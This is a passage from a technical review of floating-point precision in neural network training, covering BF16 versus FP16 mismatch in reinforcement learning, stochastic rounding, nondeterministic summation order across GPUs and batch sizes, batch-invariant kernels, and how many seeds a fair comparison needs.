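Removing the mismatch prevented collapse, and changing only the rounding of the weights closed the gap in speed. The original comparison between BF16 and FP16 can't separate these effects, because FP16 reduces both the mismatch and the rounding error in the weights. The division between the effects isn't perfect, because on the zebra puzzles, changing how the program made the copy also prevented most of the collapses, even though the usual ratio had stayed close to 1.

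FP16 may not be practical for the largest models. In preliminary tests on a 397-billion-parameter model, Nazemi and colleagues saw frequent overflows at a loss scale of only 1,024. Each overflow made the program skip an update, which wasted the answers generated for that update.

### Where to round

Both studies of stochastic rounding found that applying it only to the generator's weights isn't enough. Reward levelled off well below that of FP16 in the tests by Nazemi and colleagues, and the other study reported complete collapse. Both recommend making one stochastically rounded copy of the weights after each optimiser step and using it in the generator and in the trainer's forward pass. Neither found a benefit from also using stochastic rounding in the backward pass.

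The two studies differ on whether the generator and trainer need identical copies of the weights. Nazemi and colleagues got the same learning curve when they drew new random numbers for every forward pass, which gave the generator and trainer slightly different weights. According to the other study, an identical copy is essential, but its reported failures came from a trainer that rounded to nearest, not from one with its own randomly rounded copy. Nazemi and colleagues also used about five times as many answers per optimiser step, which may have averaged out more of the noise. A direct test with small batches would settle the question, but a shared copy is safer and needs fewer random numbers.

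### A task where the lag helped

The unbiased copy did worse than round to nearest in only one pair, on list functions, a task where the model must infer a rule from examples. By step 29, the model with the unbiased copy had stopped explaining its reasoning and wrote only short final answers. Its accuracy levelled off at 52.3%. With round to nearest, the model kept writing explanations of about 600 tokens and reached 66.8%.

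Here the lag apparently kept the generator from settling too early on a style that earned quick rewards. The study then deliberately restored a lag by sending the generator a running average of the master weights, still with unbiased rounding. Averaging over roughly 20 steps raised accuracy to about 71% in two runs, and averaging over roughly 100 steps gave 66.6%. A lag can therefore be useful, but with round to nearest its length depends on the size of each weight and the learning rate, not on what would suit the task.

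## Why identical training runs diverge

Two training runs with the same code, data, starting weights and random seeds can still produce different networks. This usually happens because the computer adds the same numbers in a different order and so rounds differently. The same effect contributes to the mismatch in reinforcement learning.

Adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the total. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, where the next number above 1 is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the spacing, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 leaves the total at 1, because rounding discards each small number as it is added (absorption). FP32 gives the same total in both orders here, but order still affects other FP32 sums, such as that of 0.1, −0.1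 and 0.2.

### Where the order changes

A GPU often divides a long sum among its cores. In an atomic addition, each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions depends on timing and can change from run to run. The forward pass of a language model typically uses no atomic additions, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, but the backward pass of FlashAttention does use them.

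Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, repeated one such backward pass ten times on the same BF16 inputs. The largest deviation in the gradient averaged $2.4\times10^{-4}$ with full attention and $4.9\times10^{-4}$ when tokens could not attend to later ones. These are the gaps between adjacent BF16 values near 0.05 and 0.1, so the runs probably differed by one unit in the last digit.

The order of addition can also depend on the batch size. With a small batch, a program may need to split each dot product among several cores to keep them all busy, so many libraries switch methods as the batch grows. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results differed by up to 1,669. The products in each sum nearly cancel, but their absolute values total about 2 billion, so the difference is less than a millionth of that total.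 On a public server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests.

Training systems also split sums across GPUs, so changing the number of GPUs changes the order in which numbers are added. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four GPUs instead of two. Even before any training, this changed 18 times as many predicted tokens in MXFP4 as in BF16. One likely reason is that neighbouring FP4 values are far apart, so a tiny difference that pushes a number across a rounding boundary changes its rounded value by a large amount.

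Runs can also diverge on different hardware, because tensor cores of different generations add different numbers of products at once and keep different numbers of digits. Runs can diverge even on one machine, because some software times several kernels and uses the fastest, which may change from run to run.

### How a last-digit difference grows

Suppose the weights of two runs differ by $d$ in a direction where the loss has curvature $h$. To first order, one step of gradient descent changes the difference to

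$$(1-\eta h)\,d.$$

The difference shrinks if the curvature $h$ is between 0 and $2/\eta$, and grows if $h$ is negative or larger than $2/\eta$. If it grows by 1% per step, it becomes ten billion times larger in about 2,300 steps.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier twice with everything identical except the last bit of one FP32 weight. This is the smallest possible difference, such as −0.0066514308 versus −0.0066514313. The accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three. By the end of training the accuracies were close again, at 90.0% and 90.12%. In a linear model, whose loss is convex, the same kind of change altered no test predictions, but adding one hidden layer made training unstable.

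In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues studied when training is most sensitive to small changes. They copied a network partway through training, changed the copy slightly, and trained both versions on the same data in the same order. They compared the two networks by the distance between their weights, the similarity of their internal activations and the loss barrier, which is the largest rise in loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. A barrier of zero suggests that both networks are in the same valley of the loss.

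Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a large barrier. Reordering the neurons to match the two networks did not lower it, which suggests they had learned different functions. The same changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the initial weight scale left a barrier.

The distance between the weights did not grow exponentially, although the simple formula predicts that it would if the curvature were constant. It followed nearly the same curve whatever the size of the initial change, so higher precision may do little to keep two training runs close once they differ at all.

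Summers and Dinneen found that delaying the randomness reduced variation less. When they introduced it after 50 of 500 passes, the final accuracies varied almost as much as when it was present from the start. Their runs kept receiving different random choices from then on, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one change and kept everything else identical. Rounding differences recur at every step, so in this respect they are more like the randomness in Summers and Dinneen's experiment.

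In tests by Kwok and colleagues, a longer learning-rate warm-up, larger batches and wider, shallower networks made training more stable, while Adam and weight decay made it less stable. Fine-tuning was usually more stable than training from scratch, but for some language models, longer pretraining made fine-tuning more sensitive.

### Individual predictions and average quality

Runs that diverge usually end with similar average scores but disagree on many individual examples. Summers and Dinneen compared runs that differed by one bit with runs in which every source of randomness varied.

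| Task | Standard deviation of the score: one bit / everything | Predictions on which two runs disagree: one bit / everything |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small images, 14-layer network | 0.21 / 0.26 points | 10.6% / 10.7% |
| ImageNet, photographs, 18-layer network | 0.09 / 0.10 points | 20.6% / 20.7% |
| Penn Treebank, text | 0.19 / 0.18 in perplexity | 17.7% / 17.4% |

The two columns are consistent with each other. On CIFAR-10, two runs disagree on about 1,060 of the 10,000 test images. If chance decided which run was right about each of these images, their scores would typically differ by $\sqrt{1060}\approx33$ images, or 0.33 percentage points. That corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.23 points for a single run, which is close to the measured values.

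Rounding can also change a trained language model's answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs and three batch sizes. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so in exact arithmetic every set-up would give the same answers. Each cell of the table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points, for two sets of mathematics problems, first AIME'24 and then MATH500.

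| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 / 1.04 | 5.74 / 1.12 | 0 / 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 / 1.59 | 6.00 / 0.73 | 0 / 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 / 0.83 | 0 / 0.36 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 / 0.94 | 1.30 / 0.34 | 0 / 0.13 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before answering, so they have more chances to diverge. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up, while in another "have" was narrowly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one word differs, the rest of the answer can differ too. On MATH500, the first model gave diverging answers to more than 90% of the problems in BF16 and to 2.2% in FP32.

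The 9.15-point figure is largely due to the small size of the test. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, and deciding each one by coin toss would give a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Averaging over many answers removes most of the variation. With random sampling and 64 answers per problem, the same model's score varied by 0.37 points across six set-ups in BF16 and by 0.74 in FP32, so higher precision no longer helped.

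### What repeatability costs

The most direct remedy is to fix the order of addition. FlashAttention-3 has a mode in which the cores add their parts of the query gradient in a set order, but cores then have to wait their turn. Qiang and colleagues reduce the waiting by rearranging the work. In one of their schedules, each core starts on a different block of queries, so two cores rarely need to update the same gradient at once. This made the repeatable backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast and whole transformer blocks about 5% faster on average. *DeepSeek-V4* describes another method, in which each core has its own buffer and the program adds the buffers in a fixed order at the end.

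A kernel that always adds terms in the same order at one batch size can still use a different order at another. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add the terms for each token in the same order however many other requests share the batch. For example, when computing attention over 1,000 earlier tokens, the kernel always splits them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of dividing them according to how many cores are free.

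The lab tested the kernels by giving a 235-billion-parameter model the same prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The standard kernels produced 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the inference engine SGLang adopted this work, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34% in SGLang.

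Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request, including those that don't need repeatable answers. Their system generates tokens with the fast kernels. It then checks the tokens only for requests that need repeatable answers, and redoes any that fail.

Batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) produces bitwise-identical results across GPU architectures by using only multiply-add operations that follow the IEEE standard.

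Higher precision makes differences rarer but does not eliminate them. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and less than 3.4% of its answers diverged.

The order of addition doesn't matter if every partial sum is exact. Rhyner and colleagues noticed that sums of FP4 products often meet this condition. All FP4 values are multiples of 0.5 with magnitude at most 6, so each product is a whole number of quarters, at most 144 in magnitude. If all blocks have the same scale, a sum of 4,096 products is at most 589,824 quarters, far below the 16.8 million up to which FP32 represents every whole number exactly. Blocks with different scales require a smaller common unit, so totals measured in that unit can exceed the limit.

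CertiSum checks whether the absolute values of the products, measured in this unit, could add up to more than FP32 can hold. If they could, it recomputes the sum exactly. Otherwise, it keeps the fast result. In a test with real text, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of the outputs. Training an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps gave bit-for-bit identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips. On the AMD chips, the results also stayed identical when the work was divided differently. Much of the extra time goes to attention and weight gradients, for which CertiSum usually computes the sums exactly without checking first.

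The table compares the costs. It includes two systems from Rhyner and colleagues' survey of earlier work: Megatron Core, a training library from NVIDIA, and OPEN-1B, which replays training on different hardware.

| Method | Result stays the same when | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order in FlashAttention-3 | the run repeats | up to 37.9% lower throughput in the backward pass of attention |
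| Megatron Core | the run repeats | 2% more time |
| First batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines Lab | the batch size changes | 62% more time (42 seconds instead of 26) |
| FP32 throughout, Yuan and colleagues | the set-up changes, in most cases | twice the time and memory of BF16 |
| CertiSum | the number or make of GPUs changes | 12% to 61% more time than ordinary MXFP4 with larger inputs |
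| OPEN-1B | the hardware changes | 5.2 to 6.8 times the time of BF16 training |

These figures come from different models and tasks, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Repeating a run on the same machines adds little overhead, and most of the overhead comes from allowing the set-up to change.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

A repeatable run gives the same result every time, but that result is only one of many the method could have produced. Using the same seed for two methods doesn't make the comparison fairer. If changing one bit alters the outcome as much as changing the seed does, any real change to the method will do so too.

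Researchers therefore need several runs of each method. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ the true difference between the methods. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. With the CIFAR-10 value of $\sigma=0.26$ points, a difference of 0.5 points takes about 5 runs per method, 0.2 points about 27, and 0.1 points more than 100. When $n$ is small, it is safer to add one or two runs, because the estimate of $\sigma$ is itself uncertain.

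Most laboratories cannot repeat a large pretraining run even five times. They can instead measure $\sigma$ on smaller models and treat differences of that size as noise, although the variation may differ at full scale. Running more seeds does not make up for a test with too few questions.

### Replaying recorded batches

Repeatability is more useful for finding faults. If a run diverges, engineers can return to a checkpoint and replay the recorded batches with the same optimiser state, random numbers, kernels and number of GPUs. If the failure recurs at the same step with the same bits, they can study it as often as they like. Without repeatable arithmetic, a failure that disappears on replay may have depended on the exact order of some additions.

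Changing one part of the computation to FP32 and continuing the run also sends training down a different path, so the failure may disappear by chance. Computing the gradient twice from the same weights and batch, once in each precision, is a more reliable test because the difference has no time to grow. This kind of comparison exposed the gradient error in the study of BF16 attention.

Comparing two runs can also locate software and hardware faults. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes a system that records a short fingerprint of the tensors at matching points in two runs and finds the first place where the runs differ. Ordinary differences in rounding would trigger false alarms, so OpGuard has to control them first. At ByteDance it has diagnosed more than twenty problems in production training, including hardware that silently corrupted data, and cut the time to find them from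 days to minutes.
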